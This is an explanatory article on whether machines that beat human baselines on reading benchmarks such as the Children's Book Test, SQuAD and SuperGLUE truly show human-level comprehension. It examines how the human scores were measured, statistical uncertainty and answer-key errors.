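# Does beating the human score on a reading benchmark show human-level comprehension?

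## What does a fill-in-the-blank reading test ask, and what is its human score?

Schools test reading comprehension, the ability to understand a written text, by giving pupils a passage and asking questions about it. Artificial intelligence researchers test computer programs in much the same way. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, so that anyone can compare systems. Many benchmarks also include a score that people achieved, and since 2015 machines have passed that human score on one reading test after another. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) compared the best systems with people on eight popular benchmarks of natural language understanding (NLU) in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, and the systems were ahead on six.

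Whether beating the human score on a reading benchmark means that machines now understand text at least as well as people do depends on what the questions test and where the human score comes from. Both are easiest to see in the simplest kind of test, in which the reader fills in a missing word.

### The cloze question

In a cloze question, the reader has to restore a word that has been deleted from a text. Wilson L. Taylor coined the term in 1953, from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' name for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Taylor wanted to measure how readable texts were, not how well people could read. The readability formulas of the day used features such as sentence length. Taylor instead gave people a text with words missing and counted how many they could restore, with a higher count meaning a more readable text. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and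 Foltýnek, 2026) describes the standard procedure: take a passage of around 300 words, leave the first and last sentences whole, delete every fifth (or seventh, or twelfth) word in between, and accept only the exact word that the author wrote.

Taylor deliberately chose which words to delete by counting, which gives a rough sample of every kind of word in the text, including "of" and "the". In an ordinary school exercise ("The capital of France is ____"), the examiner instead removes a particular word because it carries a fact the pupil ought to know. Taylor draws this contrast in a passage quoted in Matuschak's notes on the 1953 paper.

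By 1956 Taylor had suggested that the same procedure could measure the reader. Test makers later changed it in two ways that matter for the machine tests. Some stopped counting words to place the gaps and chose them by a rule instead, such as removing only words that a reader needs the wider passage to restore. Others offered a list of possible answers, which makes the test easier because the reader no longer has to produce the word. A 1977 version took its wrong answer at random from the surrounding passage, much as computer scientists did four decades later.

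### The same question for a machine

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, describe the machine form of the task with four parts: a passage *d*, a question *q* containing a gap, a set of candidate answers *A*, and one correct answer *a*, which belongs to *A*. The system receives *d*, *q* and *A* and must pick *a*. Its score is its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. A cloze answer is either right or wrong, so scoring is simpler than on reading benchmarks that ask the system to mark a stretch of the passage or write an answer freely.

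The Children's Book Test, which Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, built at Facebook, is the standard example. Each of its questions is a run of 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book. The first 20 are the passage, and the 21st has a word missing. Here is an invented item in that format:

> 1 The miller went to market and left his daughter Anna alone at the mill. 2 Before he went he locked the flour store. 3 "Keep the key safe," he told her, "and let nobody in." 4 Anna looked about for a hiding place. 5 The jug on the shelf was too small. 6 The basket by the stove had a hole in it. 7 At last she took down the old clock from the wall, put the key inside and hung it up again. 8 Then she sat down to her bread. 9 Soon there came a knock at the door. 10 A pedlar stood there with a goose under his arm. 11 "I have walked since dawn," he said, "and my goose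 is hungry." 12 Anna was sorry for them both. 13 She gave the pedlar half her bread. 14 The goose would not touch it. 15 "She eats nothing but flour," said the pedlar. 16 Anna thought of her father's words. 17 Then she looked at the goose, which was very thin. 18 "Wait here," she said, and shut the door. 19 She climbed on a stool and reached up. 20 Her hands shook a little.
>
> 21 She opened the back of the \_\_\_\_\_ and felt inside for the key.
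>
> Candidates: basket, bread, clock, door, goose, jug, shelf, stool, stove, wall.

The answer is "clock", as sentence 7 makes clear. Someone who saw only the last sentence could rule out the goose and the bread, but would have to guess between the clock, the basket and perhaps the stove. The program that builds the test picks the nine wrong answers at random from words in the passage of the same type as the right one, so all ten candidates here are common nouns. The four types are names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions. Blind guessing scores 10%. The real passages are longer than this example, averaging about 445 words in the test portion.

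The other early machine test, CNN/Daily Mail, takes its passages from news articles and makes its gaps by deleting a name from one of the bullet points that summarise each story on the two news sites. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, also replaced every name with a code, such as "ent212" for Jeremy Clarkson, and reshuffled the codes each time an item came up. They did this so that a system could not answer using information about the people from outside the passage.

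### Why these tests were cheap and large

Writing comprehension questions by hand is slow. MCTest, a reading test from 2013, had 660 children's stories with four questions each. These were enough to test a system, but far too few to train the neural networks that came into use around 2015, which learn from very large numbers of solved examples.

A program can make cloze questions from existing text by removing a word of the right type and recording it as the answer. Hill and colleagues made 669,343 training questions from 98 children's books and kept ten more books for checking and testing. The CNN/Daily Mail test has about 1.4 million questions. A year later, Bajgar and colleagues applied the children's-book method to more than ten thousand books and produced 14 million questions. A group of models trained on these questions passed the published human score on common nouns.

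Software makes the questions, and nobody reads them before they are used. For *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 questions from the CNN half by hand. In 8 of them, the software had confused who was who in a way that spoiled the question. Another 17 were so ambiguous or hard that the researchers doubted a person could answer them with confidence.

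### The human score and what surrounds it

The human baseline of a benchmark is the score reported for people on it, and particular people obtained it under particular conditions. For the Children's Book Test these were 15 native English speakers, who attempted a random tenth of the questions. Some saw the whole item and others only the sentence with the gap. Hill and colleagues report these accuracies:

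| Missing word | Gap sentence only | With the 20 sentences before it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% |

So the passage helps people a lot with names and nouns but hardly at all with prepositions. Later researchers therefore worked mostly on those two categories, and "the human score" on this test usually means the 81.6% in the rows for names and nouns.

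People miss nearly one noun in five in books written for children, and part of the reason may be the answer key, the recorded answers against which people and machines are marked. In a cloze test, the key accepts only the word the author wrote. If a character sits "by" the fire and a reader picks "near", the reader is marked wrong, though Hill and colleagues suspected that several of the offered prepositions were sometimes acceptable. Such errors and ambiguities put a ceiling on the test, the highest score any reader could reach. Chen and colleagues thought that the 25 bad items among their 100 CNN questions would make it hard to score much above 75%, lucky guesses aside. A human score well short of 100% can therefore mean that people read badly or that the test is faulty, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

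A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. This definition doesn't depend on human scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that systems may all have passed the human score and still differ measurably, in which case the benchmark can still rank them.

There is also plain chance. A test contains a limited number of questions, and a different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that accident. For a score *s* (written as a fraction) on *n* questions it is

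√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

The test portion of the Children's Book Test has 2,500 questions for each word type, so the human score on common nouns is based on about 250. With *s* = 0.816 and *n* = 250, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0245, or about two and a half percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 77% to 86%. The score of a machine that answered all 2,500 questions has a much smaller standard error, so most of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the human score. If the two scores are treated as independent, the machine would need a lead of about five points before one could rule out luck at the usual standard.

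This formula probably still understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that each question is a separate draw. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading benchmark where many questions share a passage and the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The Children's Book Test may have a similar problem, since its test questions all come from five books. The formula also fails for extreme scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that a system that gets every question right on a short test receives a standard error of zero, as though its ability were known for certain.

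### From the score to the claim

A machine scores higher than the human baseline, and someone concludes that it comprehends text at a human level. Psychologists have long experience with this kind of step. On one influential account of test validity, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, one should ask what evidence and assumptions connect a score to the interpretation that people put on it. Here the connection needs three premises:

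1. The human number represents what readers can do.
2. The questions require comprehension.
3. Success on these questions carries over to other texts and other questions.

Each can fail while the other two hold.

Even if the questions are excellent, a machine that beats a baseline set by hurried or careless people has only beaten careless reading. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that human baselines come from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. Fifteen native speakers fall far short of that standard. The conditions were also unequal, because the machines had trained on 98 children's books and the people had not. Hill and colleagues remark, half-jokingly, that it might have been fairer to make their volunteers read all 98 first.

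Even if the human score is sound, some questions can be answered without reading the passage. Hermann and colleagues mention a Daily Mail headline about a "hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast ____". A program that has only counted which words follow which in the newspaper will fill in "cancer" as reliably as a careful reader. Their codes for names were meant to prevent this kind of shortcut. The Children's Book Test keeps the original words to reward background knowledge, which leaves more room for answers that depend little on the passage.

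Finally, even if the people did their best and the questions demand real understanding, the result may not apply to other kinds of reading. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat the questions in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and the way they were sampled limits what a score can predict. In their example, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is little evidence of skill with awkward numbers. The Children's Book Test contains only stories, and each question has one missing word to fill in. A system could follow every one of those stories and still misunderstand a rental contract, or be unable to explain why Anna opened the clock.

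If a premise fails, the machine may still comprehend what it reads, but the evidence for that would have to come from something other than this score.

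## What happened when a model passed the human score on the Children's Book Test?

Programs beat people on part of the Children's Book Test in the paper that introduced it. *The Goldilocks Principle*, by Hill and colleagues, compared 15 volunteers with 17 programs or variants of programs, and five of these scored higher than the volunteers on prepositions. The better-known result came a year later, when a program passed the human score on common nouns by a much smaller margin.

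### Prepositions and verbs in 2015

The programs that did best on prepositions were mostly language models, systems trained to predict words from the surrounding text. The most successful was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. Hill and colleagues trained theirs on the 5.5 million words of the 98 training books. To answer a question, the program put each of the ten candidates into the gap, calculated the probability of the whole sentence, and chose the candidate that made it most probable.

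The LSTM got 79.1% of the prepositions right with the 20-sentence passage and 80.2% without it. People got 70.8% with the passage and 67.6% without. Even a crude language model based on counts of sequences of up to five words got 76.8%. The LSTM's eight-point lead over people who had the passage is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of that difference is about three points.

Hill and colleagues suspected that when more than one of the offered prepositions was acceptable, people preferred the less frequent one. A language model tends to choose the more frequent one, which is more likely to be the word the author wrote, so a high score on the preposition questions need not reflect understanding.

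The result for verbs was similar when people and the LSTM saw only the sentence with the gap. People scored 71.6% and the LSTM scored 81.3%. The paper's explanation is that the LSTM had adapted to the verbs in children's books, while people were misled by their knowledge of other kinds of English. The remark about making the volunteers read the 98 novels refers to this difference. With the passage, people scored 82.8% and the LSTM scored 81.8%. The paper's introduction describes the wider passage as unimportant for verbs, but its results show that people gained 11 points from it, about three standard errors.

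The LSTM scored far below people on names and common nouns, with 41.8% and 56.0% against 81.6% for people on both. Having the passage raised its score on names by one point, while people gained nearly thirty. The best program in the paper on these two word types was a Memory Network, which compares the words around the gap with short stretches of text around each mention of a candidate. It scored 66.6% on names and 63.0% on nouns. Its score on nouns was slightly below the 64.4% that people scored without seeing the passage.

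Researchers then concentrated on names and nouns. Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016) explained in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* that they did so because LSTMs had already reached human level on prepositions and verbs. Success on those questions had thus become a reason to stop using them, while the same success on nouns would count as progress in reading. There was some justification for the difference, because people plainly did use the passage to find the nouns.

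### How the Attention Sum Reader picks an answer

Kadlec and colleagues at IBM Watson in Prague built the Attention Sum Reader, the program that passed the human score on nouns. It can only point to a word in the passage, which it does in six steps.

1. A table turns every word into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The numbers are random at first and training adjusts them.
2. One neural network goes through the passage from beginning to end and another goes from end to beginning. At each word position *i* the program joins the states of the two networks into a single vector, *f*ᵢ(*d*), which represents the word together with its surroundings. The same word therefore gets a different vector in each place where it occurs.
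3. A second pair of networks goes through the sentence with the gap. Here the program keeps only the final state of each, which gives one vector *g*(*q*) for the whole question.
4. The program multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This number, the dot product, is large when the surroundings of a word suit the gap. A standard formula then converts the numbers for all positions into positive weights that add up to one: *s*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ(*d*) · *g*(*q*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*d*) · *g*(*q*)).
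5. If a word occurs several times, the program adds up its weights.
6. The candidate with the largest total is the answer.

During training, the program receives the right answer *a* with each question and learns to put more weight on it. It does this by adjusting all its numbers to reduce −log *P*(*a* | *q*, *d*), where *P* is the total weight from step 5, rescaled as a probability.

The invented story about Anna and the key shows what the fifth step does. "Clock" occurs once in the passage and "goose" four times. Suppose the mention of "clock" gets a weight of 0.30 and each mention of "goose" gets 0.05. "Goose" then totals 0.20, and the program correctly answers "clock". If each mention of "goose" gets 0.08 instead, the total is 0.32 and the program answers "goose", even though "clock" fits the gap much better than any single mention of "goose" does.

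Kadlec and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards frequent words. They found that accuracy fell considerably when the right answer appeared less often in the passage than the other candidates. The bias usually helps, though, because the right answer tends to be one of the frequent words. Hill and colleagues had tried a program that picks the candidate that occurs most often in the passage, and it got 33.5% of names and 28.1% of nouns right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

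Earlier systems had calculated similar weights but used them to blend the vectors of the passage words into one, and then looked for the answer closest to the blend. Kadlec and colleagues give the example of a text in which people see a UFO in January and again in March. Asked for a month, a blending system may land halfway between these two good answers and choose February. A system that points at words in the passage can't make this mistake. It also can't give an answer that is missing from the passage, but that doesn't lower its score on this test, because the right name or noun always occurs there.

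Trained on the test's own training questions, a single copy of the program scored 68.6% on names and 63.4% on nouns. Scores varied between copies that differed only in their random starting numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.5 points depending on the test. The researchers therefore also averaged the probabilities from dozens of copies. The best of these groups, called ensembles, scored 71.0% on names and 68.9% on nouns, still more than ten points behind people.

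### Fourteen million questions

Other groups soon improved on the design, but their best results added only 1 point on names and 2.1 on nouns. Bajgar and colleagues, three of the four people behind the Attention Sum Reader, barely changed the program but trained it on far more data. Their training set, BookTest, has 14 million questions, more than 60 times as many as the Children's Book Test provides for training on names and nouns combined. They took the noun questions from 3,555 books and the name questions from 10,507. They removed every edition of the books used in the test questions so that the program could not train on the test stories.

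Training on the original questions took about two hours. On BookTest it took two weeks on a single graphics processor. These are the scores on the test questions:

| | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People, gap sentence only | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| People, with the passage | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Memory Network (2015) | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Attention Sum Reader, best ensembles, original training questions | 71.0% | 68.9% |
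| Best rival designs, original training questions | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Attention Sum Reader, one copy, BookTest | 76.2% | 80.8% |
| Attention Sum Reader, ensemble, BookTest | 78.4% | 83.7% |

So the human score fell on nouns only, and only to an ensemble, in this case of five copies. The best single copy stayed just below it. (The introduction to the paper says that it was names on which the ensemble reached the human level. The results show that it was nouns.)

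The program had hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from the larger number of training questions, but the kind of book mattered too. When Bajgar and colleagues trained on a sample of BookTest no larger than the original training set, accuracy on the Children's Book Test was around 10% lower than with the original questions. This happened even though they had built BookTest using Hill and colleagues' procedure for the Children's Book Test, with books from the same online library, Project Gutenberg, and thought the two sets were about as similar as separate sets can be. The program had evidently learned things specific to children's books, and it needed many more books of other kinds to make up for their absence.

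### Is 2.1 points a lead?

The ensemble scored 83.7% on nouns, and people scored 81.6%. Whether this 2.1-point gap could be luck depends on how many answers each score is based on. The ensemble answered all 2,500 noun questions, so its score has a standard error of 0.7 points.

The standard error of the human score is about 2.5 points if the score rests on 250 answers. The figure of 250 is an inference, but the published results support it. Hill and colleagues collected 2,000 answers, which makes 250 for each of the eight combinations of word type and condition if the split was even. All eight scores are also whole numbers of 250ths. For instance, 81.6% is exactly 204 out of 250.

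To get the standard error of the difference, one squares the two errors, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.0245² + 0.0074²) = 0.0256

The ensemble's lead over the volunteers is 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.6. That is 0.8 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from about 3 points behind to 7 points ahead. If the ensemble and the volunteers were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. If the volunteers had answered six more of the 250 questions correctly, they would have scored higher than the ensemble.

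The same goes for names, where the ensemble was 3.2 points behind, or 1.2 standard errors. These scores aren't good evidence that the ensemble was better than the volunteers at nouns or worse at names. They do show that it had roughly caught up with them on both, and no program had come close to doing that a year earlier.

This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although the people answered a random tenth of the questions the ensemble answered. Comparing the two on the same 250 questions would have been better, because then neither could have had an easier set. Bajgar and colleagues do not report the ensemble's score on that subset.

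### The questions that the ensemble missed

Bajgar and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could still improve on their result, so they took 100 questions that the ensemble had answered wrongly, 50 on names and 50 on nouns, and gave them to ten people from their own laboratory. None of the ten was a native English speaker. Each received different questions and had unlimited time. They all knew that a machine had failed on these questions, which the researchers hoped would motivate them.

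They answered 66% of the name questions correctly (33 of 50) and 82% of the noun questions (41 of 50). With so few questions, the standard errors are large, nearly 7 points for names and more than 5 for nouns.

The noun result is surprising because the ten non-native speakers, given questions selected because the machine had got them wrong, did as well as the 15 native speakers had done on ordinary noun questions (81.6%). Unless the selected questions happened to be easy for people, the non-native speakers would have scored well above 82% on an ordinary sample. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that the original human scores may have been too low. They also allow that some questions may be easy for machines and hard for people, in which case the non-native speakers' success on the machine's failures is weaker evidence of how they would do on the rest.

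From these figures they calculated what a perfect combination of the two would score, a system that is right whenever either the ensemble or a person is right. Let *m* be the ensemble's accuracy and *h* the people's accuracy on the questions it missed. The combination gets everything the ensemble got, plus a share *h* of the remainder:

combined score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

For nouns in the test questions, this is 0.837 + 0.163 × 0.82 = 97.1%, and for names it is 0.784 + 0.216 × 0.66 = 92.7%. However, the 100 questions came from the validation set, a separate group of questions used to check systems during development. The ensemble did slightly better on that set, and the same sum gives 97.4% for nouns and 94.0% for names. Bajgar and colleagues write "over 96%" for nouns and "over 92%" for names, which is slightly cautious for nouns.

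Neither figure is a human score. In the formula, *m* credits the combination with every question that the ensemble answered correctly, whether or not a person could have answered it. The ten colleagues never saw those questions. If *x* is the share of them that people would have got right, then the human score is

human score = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

and the combined figure is what comes out if *x* is 1, meaning that people never miss a question that the machine can answer. People do make slips, and the answer key of a cloze test accepts only the author's word, so *x* will be less than 1. With an *x* of 0.9 the human score on the noun test questions would be about 89%, and with 0.95 it would be about 93%. The combined figures are therefore upper limits on what these people would have scored. They are useful for the purpose their authors had in mind, which was to show that most of the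 remaining questions had findable answers and that the test was still worth using.

### GPT-2 and the choice of a human score

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model much larger than the ones from 2015. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, but had not trained it on Children's Book Test questions. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested it much as Hill and colleagues had tested their LSTM. They put each candidate into the gap and chose the one that made the candidate and the rest of the sentence most probable. GPT-2 got 93.3% of the nouns and 89.1% of the names right.

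These scores are for the validation questions, 2,000 of each type, because one of the test books was also in the training data. The previous best scores on the same questions were the BookTest ensemble's 85.7% and 82.3%.

GPT-2 beat the 2015 human score by 11.7 points on nouns and 7.5 on names. Even the smallest of the four versions that Radford and colleagues tested, less than a tenth the size of the full model, beat the volunteers on both, with 87.7% on nouns and 83.4% on names. Yet Radford and colleagues write that performance rises with the size of the model and "closes the majority of the gap to human performance", which implies that GPT-2 was still below human level.

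In the caption to the figure that plots these results, Radford and colleagues explain that they took human performance from the BookTest paper "instead of the much lower estimates from the original paper". The caption does not give the numbers, but the results table in OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists 96% for nouns and 92% for names under "Human". These are the BookTest paper's figures for a person and a machine combined, with the word "over" left out.

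| | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| 15 volunteers (2015) | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-2's distance from the volunteers | +7.5 | +11.7 |
| "Human" column in OpenAI's table | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2's distance from that column | −2.9 | −2.7 |

The model's answers therefore score above one published human standard and below another. OpenAI chose the standard that was less favorable to its own model, and there was evidence that the older one was too low. But no group of people had achieved the new score, and its label did not indicate this.

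GPT-2's leads over the volunteers on nouns and names are both larger than chance would normally produce, since the standard error of each is about 2.5 points. But part of each lead may come from a difference in the questions. The volunteers answered test questions, while GPT-2 answered validation questions. The BookTest ensemble had scored higher on the validation questions than on the test questions, by 2 points on nouns and nearly 4 on names. If the validation questions are also that much easier for people, GPT-2's lead on names would shrink to under 4 points, which is within the range of chance, but its lead on nouns would still be close to 10.

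People who take their time, like the ten colleagues in Prague, might match GPT-2 or fall a little short because some questions are ambiguous. By the formula for the human score, people who get 82% of the ensemble's failures right would match GPT-2's 93.3% on the validation nouns if they also got about 95% of the ensemble's successes right. To match GPT-2 on names, they would need about 94%. The follow-up study didn't measure this, since it included only questions that the ensemble had missed. Measuring it would have required giving the same careful readers a random sample of the whole test.

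When GPT-2 appeared, there was good evidence that it restored missing nouns better than the 15 volunteers had in 2015. But nobody had measured how well people did with more time and motivation, so no one could say whether GPT-2 had reached "human level" on the Children's Book Test.

OpenAI had also meant to use the Children's Book Test for GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that nearly the whole test was in the model's training data. This problem, known as contamination, occurs when a model trains on test questions or the texts they come from. In 2016 Bajgar and colleagues had kept the test stories out of training by removing a few titles from a collection of books. For some other benchmarks, the GPT-3 researchers could compare the model's results on all the questions with its results on those that appeared uncontaminated.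 They could not reliably find an uncontaminated portion of the Children's Book Test, so they left the scores out. The paper therefore has no GPT-3 score to compare with either human figure.

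## How are human scores measured, and how far can they be trusted?

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft made international news by passing the human score on a reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Alibaba's system answered 82.440% of the questions exactly right and Microsoft's answered 82.650%, compared with 82.304% for people.

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The reader has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question, rather than fill in a blank as in a cloze test. For example, a paragraph about the weather comes with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity".

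Alibaba and Microsoft both made large claims. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's news site, Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, spoke of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft announced that its system could answer questions on a text "as well as a human". Press coverage went further. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, although four-fifths of those were training material.

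On the test portion's 9,533 questions, Alibaba's lead over people was 13 questions and Microsoft's was 33. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.55 points, which is larger than either lead. The true error is probably smaller because people and machines answered the same questions, but it would have to be less than a third of 0.55 points before even Microsoft's lead could be distinguished from chance.

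Researchers objected at once, mostly on other grounds. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the Valley News, Pranav Rajpurkar, who had helped design SQuAD, said there was still "quite a big jump" to go before machines could truly read. Stephen Merity, a researcher at the software company Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said it was "madness" to call it superhuman, because the systems could not signal that a paragraph lacked the answer. SQuAD's paragraphs always contained it. *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018) quotes a similar remark by Microsoft's own technology chief, that computers were still "a long way" from reading general text as people do.

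Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, as saying that the human evaluation was there "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". If people disagree about the answer to a question on a Wikipedia paragraph, the question may be bad, and the dataset's makers want to know how often that happens.

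### Exact match and partial credit

The 82.3% is an exact-match score. A reader earns it only by marking precisely the same words as one of the recorded answers. SQuAD also has a second metric, F1, which gives partial credit. Let *P* be the share of the reader's words that belong to the recorded answer, and *R* the share of the recorded answer's words that the reader marked. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

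If the recorded answer is "Scottish Parliament building" and the reader marks "Scottish Parliament", precision (*P*) is 1 and recall (*R*) is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. The exact-match score is zero. If there are several recorded answers, the score uses the closest one.

On F1 the machines were still behind. Alibaba's researchers give both scores in their paper, Wang, Yan and Wu (2018), in *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, and claim only to have passed people on exact match:

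| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Alibaba, ensemble | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| Alibaba, single program | 79.2 | 86.6 |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first system to exceed the human F1 score to September 2018, so Microsoft's system can't have exceeded it in January either.

People scored 82.3 on exact match and 91.2 on F1, so the 17.7% of their answers that were inexact must have earned an average F1 of about 0.50. The same calculation for Alibaba's ensemble gives about 0.35. People's inexact answers therefore tended to overlap a good deal with the recorded wording, while the program more often selected different text. People lost part of their exact-match score by disagreeing over where an answer begins and ends.

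### One worker marked against the others

Every test question in SQuAD has at least three answers, one from the worker who wrote the question and the rest from workers who answered it later. To get a human score, Rajpurkar and Zhang's team treated the second answer to each question as a test-taker's response and marked it against the others.

In an example from Full Fact, three workers were asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament. One marked "Edinburgh" and two marked "Scottish Parliament building". If "Edinburgh" is scored as the human answer, it gets no credit because it matches neither of the other two answers. A machine that answers "Edinburgh" gets full marks because its key contains all three. The human's key is always shorter than the machine's, since a worker's answer cannot count as a match for itself.

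The workers were also encouraged to work quickly. They were paid $9 an hour, and the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question. They had no practice round and were never told how they had done, so they could not learn how many words the answers in the key usually included.

SQuAD's makers conceded the point within months. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, write that the first version had evaluated a single person per question and therefore "likely" underestimated human accuracy. How large the underestimate was depends on what one puts in its place, and by 2020 there were several human F1 scores for essentially the same test:

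| Who answered, and how | Human F1 |
|---|---|
| Makers of a rival test, with their own method (2016) | 80.7 |
| Crowdworkers, as first published (2016) | 86.8 |
| Crowdworkers, as used for the 2018 comparison | 91.2 |
| Researchers, after practice (2020) | 95.1 |

The lowest figure comes from *NewsQA* (2016) and the highest from *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020). To get a stronger human baseline, the graduate students and postdocs on the 2020 team each answered 500 practice questions and checked their answers against the key. They then answered about 1,000 of SQuAD's validation questions, since the test questions are secret. Their average of 95.1 equalled the test score of XLNet, the best of the more than 100 systems they examined.

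These crowdworkers were unusual, so 95.1 doesn't estimate what the public would score. But the gap between the practised and unpractised readers is nearly four points of F1, while the leads that made the news in 2018 were less than one point. If the researchers' score had been the human standard, machines would have matched it in 2019, when XLNet appeared, and the best system of 2020 would have been 0.3 points ahead.

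For the second version of SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang changed both the questions and the human test. They added 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, which addressed Merity's complaint because systems now had to recognise when to abstain. They gave people a minute per question, paid them $10.50 an hour, collected an average of 4.8 answers to each question, and took the majority answer. People scored 86.9 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. It took ten months for a system to pass that F1 score. By June 2021 the best system on Stanford University's public ranking scored 90.9 on exact match and 93.2 on F1. A lead of four points on 8,862 questions is far too large to be luck. It could still come from people's lack of practice, because those who are unsure how many words to mark stay unsure when their answers are put to a vote.

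*FQuAD* (2020), a French version of the test, made a smaller correction by treating each of the three workers in turn as the candidate and averaging the results, which gave 92.1 on F1 and 78.4 on exact match. The human score then no longer depends on whose answer came second, but each candidate is still scored against a key with one answer missing.

### The ten tasks of SuperGLUE

SQuAD has one human score with a known history. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of ten language tasks with an overall ranking, has ten, and different teams obtained them in different ways. Declerck and colleagues went through them one by one. The best systems on the ranking were ahead of people on six of the ten, and on almost every task people had answered only some of the questions that the systems answered. Four of the tasks show the range:

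| Task | What people answered | How their answers were combined | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 100 questions, 3% of the test | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
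| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | All 166 items | Majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |

A human score from 100 questions is very rough. With 89 right out of 100, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the machines' 3.4-point lead on BoolQ could be due to chance. Their 2.4-point lead on RTE is smaller, but it is based on five times as many human answers and just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

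ReCoRD is the cloze test in the collection. The reader gets a passage from a news article and a further sentence with a name missing, and has to find the name in the passage. According to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), the test has more than 120,000 questions from over 70,000 articles, and crowdworkers checked every question. *ReCoRD* (2018) reported that the programs of the day were "no match for human competence". Five years later, the best system that Declerck and colleagues list had a score of 96.4, compared with 91.7 for people, who lost more than twice as many points.

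The ReCoRD workers were 2,257 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who earned about $3.60 an hour, roughly half the US federal minimum wage. Workers on six other SuperGLUE tasks earned $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues think low pay could be one reason for ReCoRD's large gap. Comparing ReCoRD with the better-paid tasks can't confirm this conjecture, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Testing it would require giving the ReCoRD questions to well-paid readers with time to spare. The conjecture is at least plausible, because better preparation added nearly four points on SQuAD and the gap on ReCoRD is 4.7.

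Even careful readers lose some points on these tasks because the answer keys contain errors. For a MultiRC question about what causes changes in the motion of a moving object, the key lists "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. The key for a BoolQ question lists shower gel as bad for washing your hair, although the passage describes it as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

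Other faults in the procedure raised the human score. On the six better-paid tasks, workers first did practice examples and checked their answers against the key. Only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test, and taking a majority vote of their answers raised the score further. A machine that beats these baselines has therefore beaten a score higher than the typical crowdworker's.

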